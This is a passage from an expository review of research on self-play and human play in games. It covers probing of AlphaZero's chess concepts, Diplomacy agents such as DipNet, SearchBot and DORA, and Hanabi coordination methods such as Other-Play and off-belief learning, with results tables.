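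McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human chess concepts inside AlphaZero's network. They used concepts that chess programmers had written as formulas, such as king safety or whether the opponent threatens checkmate on the next move. For each concept, at every layer and at many points in training, they fitted a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of a few of the network's activations that predicts the concept's value. Many concepts were easier to predict from the activations than from the network's board input, so the network had computed something related to them.

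They also tried to reproduce AlphaZero's value estimates from the difference in the number of each type of piece the two sides had. After 128,000 training steps, the implied piece values were close to those taught to beginners. Piece counts began to matter at about 16,000 steps, and subtler concepts such as king safety and mobility mattered from 32,000 steps on. A second training run developed its concepts in a very similar way.

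McGrath and colleagues discuss the limits of this evidence. A successful probe shows a correlation, so the network may contain something that merely correlates with the human concept, and it may not use the concept to choose moves. Some concepts, disproportionately those about pawns, were hard to predict. AlphaZero's development also did not simply repeat the history of human chess.

Even so, much of what chess players know appears to be about chess itself, so an agent can learn it without human games. It can't learn a signal such as the Diplomacy players' convoy to Switzerland that way.

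### Non-human play without a penalty

AlphaGo Zero's new corner sequences did not put it at a disadvantage in these matches. An opponent who doesn't recognise a move may answer it badly, which helps the program in a zero-sum game. In Hanabi, a cooperative game, both partners lose points if one misreads a hint.

Go and chess therefore can't show whether self-play damages cooperation. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero also can't show whether reinforcement learning erases what a system has learned from people, because neither was trained on human games. Testing this requires an agent that starts from human play, and a measurement of how human its play is before and after self-play. AlphaGo's second-stage network and AlphaGo Master both started from human play, but the published results for them are about playing strength.

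AlphaGo Zero's 49% to 51% isn't a reliable estimate of how closely Master matched human play. Reward doesn't separate equally good moves, so a program that started from human games could have kept more human habits and been just as strong, or it could have dropped them. The win rates don't show which happened.

### What people learned from the programs

People started learning from AlphaGo almost at once. In an informal game in 2015, Fan Hui answered a move differently from how AlphaGo's search had predicted, and in his commentary afterwards he said he preferred the predicted reply. Two years later he co-authored the AlphaGo Zero paper. In chess, the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik worked with McGrath and colleagues on their study of AlphaZero's openings, and he proposed rule changes that researchers then explored with AlphaZero.

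The broadest evidence on Go comes from Shin, Kim and colleagues in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023). They used a superhuman program to estimate the quality of more than 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021. Professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs arrived. They also played previously unseen moves more often, and those moves became more closely associated with good decisions.

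A before-and-after comparison can't exclude other causes, and the judge was itself a program of the kind the players were learning from, so some of the gain may be imitation of the moves it favours. But the result suggests that human play can move closer to machine play, so a self-taught program's agreement with professionals presumably depends on when the professionals played.

This kind of learning is easy in Go because a player can benefit from a better corner sequence even if no one else changes how they play. In Hanabi, a better way of hinting doesn't help until the player's partner adopts it too.

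In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, which first appeared in 2023, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tested whether people could learn from AlphaZero's internal representations. They extracted candidate concepts from its network and kept those that they could teach to another network and that seemed absent from human games. Four top chess grandmasters solved puzzles that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, then tried new puzzles of the same kind. All four improved, but the sample was small and practice on similar puzzles may explain some of the improvement. The study also gives little idea of what an ordinary player would make of the same positions.

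## Diplomacy: self-play from scratch and from a human starting point

The published results on AlphaGo don't show how far self-play moved it from human play. Diplomacy researchers have come closer to measuring this. Between 2019 and 2021 they built some agents that started from human games and others trained without any, then had them play each other. Most of these games used programs trained on human games instead of human players.

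### DipNet before and after self-play

Paquette and colleagues first trained DipNet to imitate people, then trained it by self-play for about 20,000 updates, with the same network playing all seven powers. Half of the reward came from gaining supply centres and not losing them. The other half came at the end of the game, when a solo winner received 34 points or the survivors of a draw split the 34 points in proportion to their centres. They used *advantage actor-critic* (A2C), which makes a move more likely if it led to more reward than the value function predicted.

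Self-play did not significantly change the agent's score on TrueSkill, a rating system for games with many players. The imitation agent scored 28.1 and the self-play agent 27.4. A single self-play agent among six imitation agents won 14.0% of its games outright, while a single imitation agent among six self-play agents won 6.2%.

Self-play changed how the agents cooperated. Paquette and colleagues ran 1,000 games among copies of each agent and counted how often a power supported another power's unit. They called such a support effective if the attack or defence would have failed without it.

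| Players | Supports given to another power | Share of those that were effective | Effective supports for others, per 1,000 supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, no messages | 14.7% | 7.7% | 11 |
| People, private messages | 14.4% | 23.6% | 34 |
| DipNet, imitation only | 7.4% | 10.2% | 8 |
| DipNet after self-play | 9.1% | 5.3% | 5 |

After self-play, DipNet supported other powers more often, but its support was effective about half as often. Paquette and colleagues concluded that the coordination it had learned from people "appears to deteriorate during self-play training". The last column, the product of the other two, is consistent with that conclusion, since the imitation agent was already below the human figure and the self-play agent was further below it. The share of supports that were effective is less clear evidence, because the imitation agent was above the human figure by about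 as much as the self-play agent was below it.

The agents in these games played with copies of themselves, so a clash of conventions can't explain the loss. Paquette and colleagues point to the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a repeated game in which two players do best together by cooperating but each gains in any single round by betraying the other. Simple reinforcement learning methods of this kind tend to learn betrayal in that game. Self-play can therefore leave an agent unable to cooperate at all, as well as lead it to cooperate in ways that people don't recognise.

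### Fictitious play and human candidate moves

*Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues at DeepMind, 2020) also starts from a network that imitated people, but uses a different training method. The agent draws a few candidate moves from one policy and samples the other players' orders from another. A value network scores the positions one turn later, and the agent plays the candidate with the highest average score. A new network learns to imitate these choices, and the process repeats.

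In the simplest version, the agent always responds to its latest policy. Exact best responses can then cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, where paper beats rock, scissors beats paper and rock beats scissors. *Fictitious play* avoids this by responding to the average of all earlier policies. The agent FPPI-2 approximates fictitious play by sampling the other players' orders from a randomly chosen earlier version of itself. This was meant to prevent cycling rather than to keep the agent close to human play, though the earliest version was the human imitation network.

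Fictitious play made little difference to how the agents did among human-like players. Averaged over the different sources of candidates, agents that responded to the latest policy scored 22.2% among six copies of DipNet, and those that responded to past policies scored 21.1% or 23.1%, depending on which value network they used. The source of the candidate moves mattered much more. (A win scored 1 here, and survivors shared the point equally if the game ran out of time.)

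| Source of candidate moves in training | One agent among six DipNets | One agent among six self-play agents |
|---|---|---|
| Human imitation network only | 25.5% | 9.3% |
| Half imitation network, half latest network | 21.4% | 15.5% |
| Latest network only | 13.7% | 14.4% |

The self-play agents in the last column were a mixture from all the training runs. An agent that considered only its latest network's proposals held its own among them but scored no more than an equal share among DipNets. Agents that considered only human-like moves scored more than an equal share among DipNets but did poorly among the self-play agents. The effect of human-like candidates therefore depended on the other players. Anthony and colleagues suggested that drawing candidates from the imitation network pulls an agent towards DipNet's style, so it can still play in groups of DipNets.

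The training curves are consistent with this. Scores in games with DipNets rose quickly and then levelled off, while scores in games with other self-play agents kept improving. Later training helped mainly against opponents trained in a similar way.

Anthony and colleagues also found that, in self-play games, powers in a position to attack each other left each other alone less often after training than before. Their findings on support differ from those of Paquette and colleagues. Their A2C agent offered support to other powers less often than the imitation agent, but the other power more often made the matching move. One group measured whether the orders matched and the other whether the support changed the outcome, so how much cooperation an agent appears to lose in self-play depends partly on the measure.

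### SearchBot

SearchBot, which became the standard opponent for later agents, combined imitation learning with search and used no self-play training. Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, trained its imitation network on 46,148 games from the site webDiplomacy, using only the moves of players with above-average ratings. To search the current turn, SearchBot takes each player's most likely moves according to the network, usually five for each unit the player has, and looks for an equilibrium among them by *regret matching*.

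Regret matching simulates the turn repeatedly. An action's regret is how much more a player would have earned in total by always choosing it than by playing as they did. In the next round, the player chooses each action with a probability proportional to its regret and ignores actions with negative regret. If attacking has a regret of 3, supporting 1 and holding −2, the player attacks with probability 75% and supports with probability 25%. To score each combination of moves, SearchBot simulates the next two or three turns with everyone playing like the imitation network, then evaluates the resulting position with a value network.

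SearchBot played 116 anonymous games on webDiplomacy and had an average score of 26.6%, with a standard error of 3.2 points, compared with 14.3% for the average person. It ranked 17th out of 901 no-press players. An agent that does badly with SearchBots is therefore failing with a program that does well in games with people, although SearchBot's use of search makes it a less faithful copy of human play.

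Gray and colleagues also checked whether separate searches of the same position settle on incompatible equilibria. They averaged the results of independent searches and found that the average was about as close to an equilibrium as each individual result. If agents that share the same networks can coordinate despite searching separately, the incompatibility between agents from different training runs probably comes from what their networks learned rather than from chance in the search.

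### How DORA learns

In 2021, Bakhtin and colleagues built DORA (Double Oracle Reinforcement learning for Action exploration) to find out whether an agent could learn Diplomacy without any human games. DORA repeats the same steps at every position of its self-play games.

DORA first uses its policy network to propose 250 candidate moves for each player, then keeps the 50 most likely. Seven players with 50 moves each have about 780 billion possible combinations, so the search samples from them.

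DORA then treats the turn as a small game. It uses the value network to score the positions that the candidate moves would lead to, and runs 256 rounds of regret matching to look for an equilibrium. It plays its own strategy from the result, but one time in ten it picks a random candidate move to explore.

Both networks learn from the equilibrium. The value network follows the update rule for V(s) from the first section, and the policy network learns to predict the equilibrium's probabilities, much as AlphaGo Zero's network learned to predict the results of its search. DORA's estimate of a position therefore depends on how copies of itself would play from there. If the copies never respond to a kind of support, training gives DORA no evidence that offering it is worthwhile.

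One weakness of these steps is that the search can't choose a move the policy network never proposes. In one game between an early version of the agent and a person, a French army stood in Tyrolia, next to Austria's centres, and the agent rated France's position highly. Only two of Austria's more than four million possible sets of orders would dislodge the army, so a random choice was very unlikely to find one, but the person soon did.

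To find such moves, DORA uses a version of *double oracle*. It solves the small game with the moves it has, looks for a better response outside the list, adds that response and solves the game again. Checking every legal move would take too long, so DORA starts from one of the likelier moves, picks a random spot on the map and gives new orders to the player's units next to that spot. In training, each search tries about 1,000 such variations. DORA adds the best one only if it raises the player's expected score by more than 0.04, and it repeats this up to six times. The finished agent found Austria's reply in Tyrolia without this search, because the policy network had learned to propose it.

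Bakhtin and colleagues first tested the method on a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, where the minimax guarantee applies. They invited five leading players of this version, including the top-ranked one on webDiplomacy, and let them practise against DORA as much as they liked. DORA won all 13 games as Austria and averaged a score of 73% in 13 games as France, the harder side to play. Its overall score was 87%, or 78% after correcting for luck in its own random choice of moves.

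### DORA with seven players

DORA's seven-player games were much longer and each search took more computation, so the researchers used a smaller network and at first trained it without double oracle. They then measured 1-versus-6 scores under sum-of-squares scoring, where an agent as strong as its opponents would average 14.3%.

| One agent | Among six DipNets | Among six SearchBots | Among six DORAs |
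|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | – | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| SearchBot | 49.4% | – | 1.1% |
| DORA | 22.8% | 11.0% | – |

DORA scored 11.0% among six SearchBots, with a standard error of 1.5 points, and SearchBot scored 1.1% among six DORAs. If either agent were simply the better player, it should have scored above 14.3%, an equal share among seven players, when it faced six copies of the other. Neither did, as you would expect if each relied on habits that the other six players didn't share. DORA did score above an equal share among DipNets, so it had learned skills that carried over to human-like opponents, as long as they were weak.

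DORA's low score among SearchBots may be partly due to a lack of skill. An agent that Bakhtin and colleagues trained from scratch without double oracle scored 3.5% among SearchBots after 300,000 updates, and 8.0% after 60,000 more updates with double oracle. That agent was still learning useful tactics, and DORA, which trained for 600,000 updates, might also have gained from more training. SearchBot's 1.1% may also have another explanation. Anthony and colleagues point out that a group of agents can be very hard to join even if its members aren't good at Diplomacy, for example if they all play fixed moves and unite against anyone who doesn't.

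The researchers therefore trained DORA a second time from a different random start. One copy of the first DORA scored 7.5% among six of the second, and one copy of the second scored 3.2% among six of the first. If one agent had simply been stronger, it would have scored above an equal share of 14.3%. More likely, each run reached its own equilibrium, much as separate runs in Hanabi arrived at different meanings for hints. Two runs show that this can happen, but not how many equilibria there are or how often runs agree.

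### Starting from human games

Bakhtin and colleagues also ran the same kind of self-play starting from networks trained on human games. The agent *HumanDNVI* (DNVI stands for deep Nash value iteration) updated all its networks during self-play. A second agent, *HumanDNVI-NPU* (for "no proposal update"), used the original imitation network to propose moves in every training game. It still trained a new policy network, but used it to propose moves only in test games. Neither agent used double oracle.

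The table gives 1-versus-6 scores with standard errors. The imitation network in the first two rows has the same architecture as the self-play agents.

| Agent | Training updates | Among six DipNets | Among six SearchBots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation network alone | none | 23.4% ± 2.2 | 2.1% ± 0.7 |
| Imitation network with search | none | 48.1% ± 2.6 | 13.9% ± 1.7 |
| HumanDNVI | 100,000 | 30.6% ± 2.4 | 20.5% ± 2.0 |
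| HumanDNVI | 300,000 | 25.3% ± 2.3 | 18.6% ± 2.0 |
| HumanDNVI-NPU | 50,000 | 45.6% ± 2.6 | 36.3% ± 2.4 |
| HumanDNVI-NPU | 100,000 | 41.4% ± 2.5 | 34.3% ± 2.3 |
| HumanDNVI-NPU | 300,000 | 35.9% ± 2.6 | 28.4% ± 2.3 |
| DORA (no human games) | 600,000 | 22.8% ± 2.2 | 11.0% ± 1.5 |

Starting from human games helped a great deal. Against SearchBots, the best agent trained this way scored 36.3%, more than three times DORA's score. Self-play also contributed a lot. The imitation network scored 2.1% on its own and 13.9%, about an equal share, with search. After 50,000 updates of self-play, the score with search rose by 22.4 percentage points.

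Further training then reversed part of the gain. Between 50,000 and 300,000 updates, HumanDNVI-NPU's score among SearchBots fell by 7.9 points, about a third of what self-play had added. The combined standard error is 3.3 points, so chance in the test games is unlikely to explain the whole drop. HumanDNVI fell by 1.9 points between 100,000 and 300,000 updates, well within error, but self-play had added less to its score. After 300,000 updates it was only 4.7 points above the imitation network with search.

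The rise and fall resemble the three-action game with X, Y and Z, where the agent's first step away from human play made it a better partner and its next step ruined the partnership. A second measurement of the decline would strengthen this reading. The 50,000-update agent was the best the researchers reported, and picking the best of several results tends to favour a lucky one. The standard errors also don't include differences between training runs, which were large for DORA.

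Against DipNets, the imitation network with search scored 48.1%, and every agent that went on to train by self-play scored lower. HumanDNVI-NPU fell to 35.9% after 300,000 updates, a drop of more than three times the combined standard error. DipNet imitates people and doesn't search, so it is the closest of these opponents to ordinary human play. This column is therefore the better evidence that training moved the agents away from people.

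But an agent can also score well among DipNets by exploiting them. Gray and colleagues built a simple agent that picks the best reply on the assumption that everyone else plays like the imitation network. It scored 67.3% among six DipNets, compared with 51.1% for SearchBot, but only 11.1% among six SearchBots. Self-play agents' scores among DipNets may therefore decline partly because the agents no longer play as if others will make DipNet's mistakes.

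Keeping the human proposals made the largest difference. After 100,000 updates, HumanDNVI-NPU scored 34.3% among SearchBots, while HumanDNVI scored 20.5%. Human proposals might just be a better list to search, since AlphaGo also played better when its imitation network proposed the moves, and Go involves no cooperation. Anthony and colleagues' results count against this explanation, because human candidate moves helped among DipNets and hurt among self-play agents.

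The trained policy was still useful. Bakhtin and colleagues also tested a version that used the human network to propose moves in the test games as well as in training. It did worse at every stage, with 25.7% among SearchBots after 50,000 updates and 22.9% after 300,000. They concluded that training improves the policy, but that letting it propose moves in the training games makes it "too-easily diverge away from human-compatible strategies".

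Human proposals limit which moves an agent considers, but the agent can still choose among them differently from a human. Even if human players would choose a particular move out of 50 plausible ones 90% of the time, the search can give it a probability of zero. The value network also keeps changing as it learns from the agent's own games. The agent can therefore drift even when the moves it considers still come from human proposals, and the falling scores of HumanDNVI-NPU suggest that it did.

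The human-start agent, HumanDNVI-NPU, was no more compatible with DORA than SearchBot had been. It scored 3.2% among six DORAs, and DORA scored 2.2% among six copies of it. Self-play that started from human play reached a different equilibrium from DORA's, one much closer to the play of human-like programs.

These opponents were programs, so the results show compatibility only with imitations of people. Bakhtin and colleagues did not test the seven-player DORA with people until 2022, in the tournament they held for its successor, Diplodocus.

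### How human the moves were

In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) measured the top-1 accuracy of the two self-play agents on 226 human games without messages.

| Agent | Human unit orders it ranked first |
|---|---|
| DORA | 29.1% |
| HumanDNVI-NPU | 37.8% |
| Imitation network behind SearchBot (different test games) | 62.9% |

DORA, which was trained without human games, matched human players on more than a quarter of unit orders. An untrained network restricted to legal orders matches 6% to 7%, according to Paquette and colleagues, so a fair amount of human play seems to follow from the game itself. Starting from human games raised agreement by only 8.7 percentage points, leaving HumanDNVI-NPU far below the imitation network.

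The imitation network's figure is inflated because the network was given the person's earlier orders for the same turn. DipNet reached 47.5% without those orders, which is still well above 37.8%, though it was tested on yet another set of games.

Self-play training may not explain the whole gap. Jacob and colleagues found that the kind of search SearchBot uses makes an imitation network much less accurate at predicting human moves, even without self-play training, because the search drops human moves that look slightly worse than the alternatives. The figures also come from finished agents, so they can't show whether HumanDNVI-NPU's moves became less human between 50,000 and 300,000 updates, while its scores among human-like programs fell.

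## Hanabi: agents that coordinate with themselves but not with people

Poor coordination is easier to distinguish from weak play in Hanabi than in Diplomacy. If two Hanabi agents each score well with a copy of themselves but badly with each other, both can play well, and the low score comes from how they play together. In Diplomacy, an agent can score badly among strangers because it coordinates badly or because its tactics are weak, and you can't tell which from its score.

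### Competent agents that fail together

Bard and colleagues took ten agents that had learned two-player Hanabi in separate runs of one method, added an agent from another method, and had every pair play 1,000 games. Each agent averaged at least 20 points out of 25 with a copy of itself. The averages fell sharply when different agents played together, and some agents scored close to zero with every partner but themselves. The results were similar with four players, when one agent joined three copies of another.

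The researchers also paired the learned agents with SmartBot, a program that follows hand-written conventions. SmartBot infers which cards it may hold by assuming that its partner follows the same conventions. The learned agents made moves that those conventions exclude, and SmartBot crashed in every game. Simple repairs led only to scores of zero.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, measured the problem more systematically. Zero-shot coordination means playing well with a new partner from the first game, with no chance to agree on anything beforehand. They started from the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then the strongest reinforcement learning method for Hanabi. For each of four versions of SAD, they trained 12 agents that differed in network design and random seed. The table gives the average two-player scores.

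| Training method | With its own copy | With the other agents trained the same way |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The four methods' self-play scores differ by less than 0.2 points, while their scores with other agents range from 2.52 to 22.07. A researcher who looked only at self-play would have no reason to prefer any of them.

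To see why a pairing failed, Hu and colleagues counted how often each action followed each hint. One SAD agent hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but an agent from another run took the same hint to mean "play your second card". When the first agent wants its partner to throw away a useless card, the partner plays a different one instead. If that card doesn't fit, as may well happen, the team loses a life. People would struggle with both codes, since nothing about the fifth colour suggests the first card or the second.

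Card prediction is an extra training task in which the agent predicts whether each of its own cards is playable, safe to discard or unknown. Hu and colleagues think it helps because it pushes agents to act on what the hints literally establish. Although the task does not involve people or partners, it raised cross-play scores slightly more than Other-Play did.

### Other-Play

Other-Play removes one source of private codes. The five colours in Hanabi are interchangeable, so you could swap all the red cards for blue ones and it would be the same game. A code that treats red differently from blue is therefore arbitrary, and separate training runs will often choose different codes. Ordinary self-play maximises J(π1, π2), the average score when player 1 follows π1 and player 2 follows π2. Other-Play instead chooses the policies to maximise

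the average over φ of J(π1, φ(π2))

where φ is a random relabelling of the colours and φ(π2) is the second player's policy with its colours relabelled. Hanabi's five colours allow 120 relabellings. In practice, each agent sees the colours shuffled in its own way in every training game, so a partner may see your red as green.

Suppose there are only two colours, and you must use a hint to tell your partner whether to play a card or discard it. The right action earns 1 and the wrong one earns 0. Suppose also that a code based on the type of hint earns 0.9, slightly less than one based on its colour.

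| Code | With an exact copy | When the partner's colours are swapped half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Red means play, blue means discard | 1 | 0.5 |
| Any colour hint means play, any rank hint means discard | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Self-play leads agents to the red-and-blue code, and Other-Play leads them to the other one. Hu and colleagues ran a similar test with ten levers, in which two players earn a reward only if they pull the same lever. Nine levers give a reward of 1 and the last gives 0.9. Strangers who each pick one of the nine at random match one time in nine, for an average reward of 0.11. Other-Play agents all pulled the 0.9 lever, so they earned 0.9 with partners from other runs. Self-play agents earned 1 with their own partner but failed with partners from other runs.

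Other-Play can still produce agents with incompatible codes. In the two-colour example, "any colour hint means discard, any rank hint means play" also earns 0.9 however the colours are relabelled. Colours and ranks are not interchangeable in Hanabi, so no relabelling turns this code into its opposite, and two Other-Play agents that chose opposite codes would score nothing together. This problem occurred in practice when one agent trained with Other-Play used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". It was the worst partner for the agent that coordinated best with the rest.

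Hu and colleagues then tested their best agent with people. They recruited 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each person played one game with the Other-Play agent and one with a strong self-play agent. The researchers used each deck twice, once with each agent, and with a different person each time.

| Partner | Average score with people | Games lost to a third mistake |
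|---|---|---|
| Other-Play agent | 15.75 ± 1.23 | 45% |
| Self-play agent | 9.15 ± 1.18 | 85% |

The Other-Play agent scored higher than the self-play agent on 15 of the 20 decks, lower on 3 and the same on 2. These scores count the cards played before the third mistake. Under the published rules, which give a score of zero after a third mistake, the self-play agent and its human partners would have scored zero in 17 of their 20 games, and the Other-Play agent and its partners in 9.

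The self-play agent averaged 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point, so it was not an extreme case of private codes. It still played badly with people, so its good cross-play score did not predict how well it would play with them.

Even 15.75 is not clearly better than the scores of older programs. Eger and colleagues wrote an agent by hand in 2017 to play well with people, and Hu and colleagues mention that it averaged about 15. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) gives an average of 17 for pairs of people on the website hanab.live. The players and decks differed, so a gap of a point or two means little.

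Other-Play also can't learn a human convention that depends on labels. If everyone in a town pulls the leftmost of the nine equal levers, an Other-Play agent still pulls the 0.9 lever and earns nothing. Other-Play's theoretical guarantee is that no designer gains by switching to another training method when the partner's designer uses Other-Play, but people don't form their habits by Other-Play. Sriraman and colleagues similarly object that people often settle on conventions shaped by their context and history even when a label-free strategy exists.

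### Scores and preferences

Scores also don't measure what people thought of their partner. In 2021, Siu and colleagues studied people playing Hanabi with learned and rule-based agents. According to *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026), people preferred the rule-based agents although the scores were similar. A team can reach the same score whether the partner's hints make sense or the person learns to ignore them.

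An agent's choice of hints also affects whether people think it is human. Fukushima and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Liang and colleagues, with 246 completed surveys, that compared an agent whose hints carried implied meanings with one that chose hints for their literal information. Of the people who played with the first agent, 41% thought their partner was human, compared with 24% of those who played with the second.

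### Off-belief learning

Other-Play removes codes that depend on which colour is which. Off-belief learning, which Hengyuan Hu, Jakob Foerster and others introduced in 2021, targets the process that gives a hint a private meaning.

Suppose your first card is useless 30% of the time, and your partner happens to give a red hint mostly when it is useless. In self-play, you find that discarding your first card after a red hint usually works, so you start doing it. Your partner then finds that a red hint gets rid of useless first cards, so they start giving it for that purpose. After enough games, a red hint means "discard your first card".

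Off-belief learning breaks this loop at the point where the receiver learns. When training estimates how good a response to the red hint is, it doesn't use the hand you actually held. It draws a new hand from those you might have held if the hint had come from a fixed *base policy*, then plays on from there with the policy it is currently learning. At level 1 the base policy picks legal moves at random. A random player gives red hints without regard to your first card, so (unless the hint itself rules something out) the card is useless in about 30% of the new hands, as it was before. Discarding it looks no better after a red hint than after any other, so the code never starts. (Fukushima and colleagues point out that even a random legal hint carries a little extra information, because the number of legal hints depends on the partner's hand.)

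A level-1 agent therefore reads hints almost literally, which is safe with strangers but wasteful. Each higher level uses the agent one level below as its base policy. A literal player has good reason to point out cards that its partner can play, so a level-2 agent can learn to treat a hinted card as probably playable, even when the hint doesn't establish it. Separate training runs have a good chance of arriving at this interpretation because it follows from what a sensible literal player would do.

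Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents*, tested the released agents. A level-1 agent, which reads hints literally, averaged 21.09 with its own copy, about three points below a level-5 agent's 24.16. They also paired agents from different levels, using five training runs of each. All the pairings among levels 2 to 5 averaged between 22.8 and 23.8, whereas the original SAD agents had averaged 2.52 with each other. Level 1 paired with level 5 averaged only 18.62. In a separate set of games using a single agent from each level, when the level-5 agent played a card immediately after its partner gave a colour hint about it, the play failed 13.3% of the time with the level-1 partner and about 1% with its own copy. The level-5 agent was still interpreting these hints by a convention that its level-1 partner did not use.

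*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) used levels 1, 2 and 4 in experiments with people. But the method has no data on how people play, so it can only match human conventions that follow from the literal meaning of hints.

### Training with a varied population

A third approach exposes an agent to many conventions and lets it work out which one its partner uses. Fictitious Co-Play, which Strouse and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains a population of agents by self-play and adds copies of them saved partway through training, so that the population includes weak partners as well as strong ones. It then trains a new agent to maximise its average reward with partners drawn at random from the population.

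The new agent needs a memory to do this well. If half the population always picks A, half always picks B, and the game has 20 rounds, the agent can guess in the first round and then copy its partner, losing at most one round. It has learned to follow, which is close to the best possible strategy when partners never change.

Fictitious Co-Play trains an agent with a population generated by self-play, so it can't teach a convention that is missing from that population. Lerer and Peysakhovich's stag hunt experiments showed that self-play can miss a convention altogether. Hu and colleagues also trained a population of agents in Hanabi and didn't get high cross-play scores, though their purpose was to discourage arbitrary codes rather than to prepare one agent for many partners.

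Sriraman and colleagues designed *ConventionPlay* to stop agents from always following their partners, by adding training partners that can switch between some conventions. They identify the conventions by running cross-play among a population of agents and grouping those that score similarly with the same partners, treating each group as one convention.

They tested it on three small tasks: a matching game of 20 rounds, a task in which two agents must meet at one of six landmarks, and an assembly task with several possible divisions of labour. In the matching game, when each convention had a different payoff, the normalised average scores were:

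| Method | Partners with one fixed convention | Partners that can follow several |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play | 37.4 | 24.0 |
| ConventionPlay | 36.6 | 52.6 |

Agents trained with ConventionPlay spent three to six rounds trying for a better convention before adopting a fixed partner's, while agents trained by most other methods switched after one to three. This persistence made them do slightly worse with fixed partners but much better with flexible ones. In the assembly task, agents trained by other methods often got stuck, each waiting for the other to commit.

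All the partners in these tests were programs, some written by hand by the researchers. Sriraman and colleagues also assume that a new partner is equally likely to follow any of the conventions, and note that human preferences may differ from those that emerge in trained populations. There were few enough conventions for an agent to try several in one game, but a Hanabi player who tries a few meanings for a red hint may lose all three lives before finding the right one.

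### How much people rely on convention

These methods leave open how much human play depends on conventions that an agent couldn't work out for itself. Hanabi allows an unusually direct measurement, because the hints given and the cards in view determine the exact chance that a card can be played. Suppose you know only that a card is red, no red cards have appeared, and your partner holds none. Three of the ten red cards are 1s, so playing the card should fail 70% of the time. If players in this position fail only 5% of the time, they are getting information from somewhere else. Fukushima and colleagues call the difference, here 65 percentage points, the *convention gap*.

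Of 9,017 plays in 425 two-player games on hanab.live, 31.4% should have failed by the literal reading, but 5.3% did, a gap of about 26 points. Choosing safe cards doesn't explain the whole gap, because 15.6% of the plays would have failed if the players had played the literally safest card in their hand on the same turns.

The gap also depends on the partner. The researchers reanalysed games from Eger and colleagues' experiment, which randomly assigned one of three hand-written agents for each game. Two of the agents chose hints according to what they wanted the person to do, and the third, named Outer, gave informative hints without any such aim. The literal risk of the cards people played was similar with all three, between 38% and 41%. People's plays failed 14.4% and 17.6% of the time with the two agents that hinted with a purpose, and 34.4% with Outer. The difference also appeared among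 people who had played with more than one agent. So people read intentions into a program's hints, and they do well when the program chooses its hints with a purpose.

A positive gap doesn't prove that the players share a convention, because a partner who prefers to point out playable cards also produces one. A larger gap doesn't mean better play either, since the level-5 off-belief agents averaged 24.16 points and the hanab.live games averaged 18.52.

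Fukushima and Puphal used the measure to compare the two populations in particular situations. The share is how often a play occurred in a given situation, and the gap is in percentage points.

| Situation | Level 5: share | Level 5: gap | People: share | People: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All plays | 100% | 21.7 | 100% | 26.2 |
| Card played straight after a colour hint on it | 40.4% | 40.3 | 29.0% | 40.9 |
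| Card played straight after a rank hint on it | 24.3% | 11.9 | 24.5% | 20.1 |
| Card played straight after a colour hint on a different card | 0.28% | 13.7 | 2.64% | 61.3 |

People and level-5 agents respond to colour hints in nearly the same way. Both take such a hint to mean that the card is playable, and both are almost always right. The agents learned this without seeing any human games, so at least this convention follows from the literal meaning of hints and some reasoning about why a partner would give them.

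They differ in the last row, which includes the *finesse*, a move that Bard and colleagues explain with three or more players. Suppose no red card has been played, the last player holds a red 2, and you tell them it is a 2. The next player can see that the red 2 isn't playable yet. The only good explanation for your hint is that they hold the red 1 themselves, so they play their newest card without having had any hint about it. One hint therefore gets two cards played. In the two-player games, people who played an unhinted card straight after a colour hint on another card were expected to fail 69.6% of the time, but they failed 5.7% of the time.

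No level of off-belief agent plays this way. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that the method may be unable to express such a hint, because it interprets each hint as if the base policy had given it, and the base policy never uses a hint on one card to refer to another. A clever player could reason out the finesse, except for which unseen card to play, which is arbitrary. The hanab.live community has settled on an answer and teaches it in a published guide. Even pairs who had played together very little had a gap of about 22 points, as you would expect if they already knew the same conventions.

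These players are enthusiasts who study a written system, so the figures probably overstate how much casual players rely on convention. The comparison also measures how similarly the two populations play, not how well they would score together.

### What an imitation of people keeps

If self-play can't supply the finesse, human games are the obvious source. Fukushima and Puphal trained an imitation policy on 1,700 human games and a control on the same amount of play by level-5 agents. When each policy played with a copy of itself, the human imitation scored zero in every game and the control scored zero in 97% of games. The researchers therefore paired each policy with a level-5 agent and measured only the imitation's own plays.

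The human imitation kept the common convention. When it played its newest card immediately after a colour hint on it, its gap was 59.9 points, close to level 5's 56.8. But after a colour hint on a different card, its gap was −5.7 points, compared with 61.3 for people. When it played a newest card that no hint had touched, it failed 95.5% of the time, 32 points worse than the literal reading predicts. Fukushima and Puphal conclude that the imitation plays unhinted cards, as people do, but not in the same situations. Those situations account for only about 1% of the plays in the training games.

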